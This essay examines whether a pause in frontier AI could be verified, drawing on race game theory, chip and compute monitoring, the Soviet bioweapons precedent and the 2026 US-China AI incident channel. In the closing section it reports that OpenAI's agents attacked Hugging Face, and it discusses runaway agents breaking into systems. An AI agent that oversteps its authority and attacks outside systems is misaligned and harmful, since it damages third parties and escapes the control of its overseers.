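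Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects the idea that AI is too dangerous for normal competition. In 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that developing it safely means developing it in the open, where others can examine it. He has also called American limits on chip exports a failure that encouraged China to build its own chips. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so Huang has an obvious interest in both claims. But his point about Chinese chips matters for verification, because chips get harder to count as more companies and countries make them.

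Others worry that controls would protect the leading companies. If every developer must slow down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead, and newcomers have to catch up under rules the leader didn't face at the same stage. This is a good reason for leading companies not to write the rules, but it doesn't show that an unregulated race would be safe.

A pause could also hold back safety research, which increasingly relies on AI. OpenAI wants each generation of models to help make the next one safer, and a long halt would deprive researchers of better assistants. Under MIRI's draft, safety researchers could keep using existing models, which partly answers this objection. But they often need to train new models to test an idea, and the same experiment can improve both safety and capability, so an inspector would have trouble classifying it as one or the other.

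### Trust and transparency in a race

Some company leaders say they would slow down if everybody did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would advocate a pause on that condition. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and uses game theory to analyze why such an agreement is hard to reach.

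In the model, two identical companies advance their technology at the same constant speed, and a company that stops can never restart. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either company is advancing, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from their existing technology.

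In one version, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β, and disaster occurs at a rate λ. When λ is greater than α, a company prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too. Getting both to stop is easy if each can see immediately when the other has stopped, because whoever stops first knows that the other will notice and follow.

If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, at an average rate ω, the company that stopped loses ground in the meantime and the danger continues. When ω is less than rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the rate at which companies discount future profits, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping first. With the values in Fudenberg and Koh's example (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), this limit is 1/15, so news would have to take more than 15 times as long to arrive, on average,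 as the disaster for this to happen. Companies that are sure of each other's good sense can therefore manage with quite slow monitoring.

Distrust does much more damage. Each company may suspect that its rival is "crazy", meaning that it will keep going whatever happens. The paper's formulas give these results for the same example when news takes twice as long to arrive, on average, as the disaster.

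| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational companies do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They always race until disaster strikes |
| About 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once or both race, and neither gains by switching alone |
| Above about 17% | They can still stop at once, and racing for ever becomes less likely as trust grows (at most about 4% when trust is 50%) |

These percentages are so low because the example assumes that disaster is close and that stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The companies would need more trust if the danger were smaller or racing were more profitable.

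Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can make things worse. If two companies have agreed to stop on the same day, each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, and when news is fast it loses little by waiting. If one company stops first, fast news helps because the other can follow sooner. In the example, suppose each company thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 times as long to arrive as the disaster, they might still stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 times as long, they always race. Stopping first is worthwhile only if news takes less than about 0.6 times as long.

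The model assumes that both companies know how dangerous the technology is, but Huang and Amodei disagree about that. It also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if the danger persists because the existing technology is dangerous. In that case, companies care less about how high the risk is than about how quickly it is growing, and a higher constant risk can prolong the race because they have less of a future to protect.

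*Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyzes a race in which companies can pause and resume. It assumes that safety research advances steadily and that disaster is possible only while the leading company is ahead of that research. The companies race when the risk is low, but when it is high the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its latest capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. This is a good argument for disclosing internal models, though *Racing to Ruin* suggests that disclosure may not be enough when trust is very low.

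### Checking computing power

Most plans for verifying an agreement rely on monitoring AI chips, because the chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and a frontier model requires thousands of them. It is less clear whether the same checks would detect automated research, which consists largely of agents running on ordinary hardware and testing their ideas in small experiments.

**Counting chips and data centres.** Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through compulsory reports, supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, then tracking new chips as factories produce them. This would limit how much AI work a country could do in secret. But a data centre running AI research agents can have the same chips as one answering customers' questions, and may draw about as much power. A chip count would therefore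 show how much automated research was possible, but not whether any was happening.

**Declarations of large training runs.** If developers declare their runs in advance, inspectors can look for chips that are busy without a declared reason. The time available depends on the size of the facility. Assuming that an H100 chip does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run would take roughly this long:

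| Number of chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

MIRI's draft sets its cap at 16 chips because, on these figures, a group that stayed within it would need five years to train a prohibited model. A large data centre could train one overnight, so monthly visits would be useless there.

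Declarations would miss most automated research. The data centre with 100,000 chips could complete about 350 training runs a day using just under 10^22 operations each, and the draft requires no approval or monitoring below that level. Agents could test many ideas this way, although they would miss methods that work only at a large scale. Regulators could instead add up the operations used in all of a project's experiments, but companies would then have a reason to split one project into several.

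The draft would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and later replace some of that access with tamper-resistant devices on the chips. Inspectors would start by distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model). That distinction wouldn't separate research from other work, because an agent designing an experiment and a chatbot suggesting a recipe are both doing inference.

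Inspectors could detect automated research fairly easily if they could read the agents' instructions and question the staff, but they would also learn the company's most valuable methods. Anthropic withheld some sensitive information even from METR, whose inspectors it had invited, and a government would probably be much more reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival country.

**Records of use.** A log of the size, type and purpose of every job would be the most useful of these checks, if the company couldn't falsify it. Inspectors could rerun a random sample of jobs on their own machines and compare the results. To detect automated research, they would also need to know who received the output. Suppose a company uses 70% of its computing power for inference, but only 40% goes to inference sold to customers. The other 30% served its own staff and agents, and inspectors could ask what they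 used it for. A company could try to disguise research as sales to a fake customer, so inspectors would also have to check some of the customers.

Even a perfect log of the computing used for research would not measure what the research achieved, since a small experiment might produce a good algorithm. Scher and colleagues accept that models could keep improving in this way under their limits on training, so they would also prohibit some research. They cite states' experience of restricting research on nuclear and chemical weapons. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 15 in eight years, fewer than the draft allows people to keep without monitoring. The limits on chips would therefore remain effective only as long as the research ban worked, and that ban is the hardest part to verify.

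In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes proposals from the Institute for Progress to speed up work on verification technology and prepare options for international cooperation. The institute also wants to extend the American lead in AI to give the US more time to manage the risks. These aims could conflict, because China has little reason to accept a verification system that it expects to preserve the American lead.

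### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because it bans weapons that can reproduce. It took effect in 1975 and prohibits states from developing, making or keeping microbes and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. States agreed to it without an inspection system. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the US and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) each have a veto.

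The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

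Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts who visited several sites in 1991 saw equipment that looked suited to weapons work, but their hosts offered civilian explanations. Ken Alibek, a senior official who left for the US in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, each side thought its rival would never stop.

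In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The US rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and the US biodefence programme without catching cheats. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

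Inspections of AI companies, like inspections for biological weapons, could miss violations or expose trade secrets. A visit that shows inspectors only rows of chips would miss automated research, and a visit thorough enough to find it could reveal how a company trains its models. Purpose is also hard to establish in both fields, because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and the same AI agents can work on safety or on a more powerful successor. The size of a stockpile is a poor guide to what its owner could soon have. A state can regrow a weapon from a small culture, and anyone who keeps a file of model weights can run thousands of copies as soon as they have the chips.

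AI development is in some respects easier to check than biological weapons development. A biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building, while training a frontier model takes a huge data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. Private companies also do most of the work on AI, and their employees talk to one another, change jobs and sometimes complain in public, which Soviet weapons scientists had much less freedom to do. These advantages will shrink if software gets more efficient and AI agents replace many of the employees.

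Governments would find it harder to agree to a ban on AI research than to bans on biological weapons or mirror bacteria, and a state that did agree would have more to gain by cheating. The US had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for germs. But companies earn billions of dollars from leading AI models, and governments expect the models to be useful in war. A ban on AI research would also stop something that companies already depend on, whereas nobody has made mirror bacteria.

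The Biological Weapons Convention had some value even though the Soviet Union violated it. Most states seem to have complied, and it gave other governments a clear rule to cite once evidence of the Soviet programme emerged. But it gave states no way to prove that they had ended their own weapons work, and no routine way to check on others they suspected of cheating. An AI agreement without inspection would have the same weakness between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

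### The US–China dialogue

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, a much more modest first step than a ban. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. This made it easier to discuss but avoided the subject that most verification plans depend on.

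After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but they gave the dialogue different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government announcing an "AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not adopt it.

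The missing details matter more than the disagreement over the name. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the US-China channel on AI incidents. The two countries also had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share.

Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said both countries' leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting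 the control of nuclear weapons.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The US requirement is still incomplete. OpenAI did not trace July's attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after the attack ended, and state law probably did not require a report. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company, the US government could not have explained the attack to China until OpenAI found the cause and chose to tell the government.

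A channel for reporting incidents would be valuable in a crisis, since a government that mistakes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack might retaliate. But like any incident reporting, it would not reveal that research had quietly accelerated. McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage now.

In November Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared tests could help the two countries measure progress in the same way, which any limit on the pace of development would require. Tests before release would still miss models that a company uses only for its own research.

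Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year. It is unclear what the meeting achieved. The September announcements include no inspections, limits on AI research or red lines, although the signatories of the 2025 call had asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.
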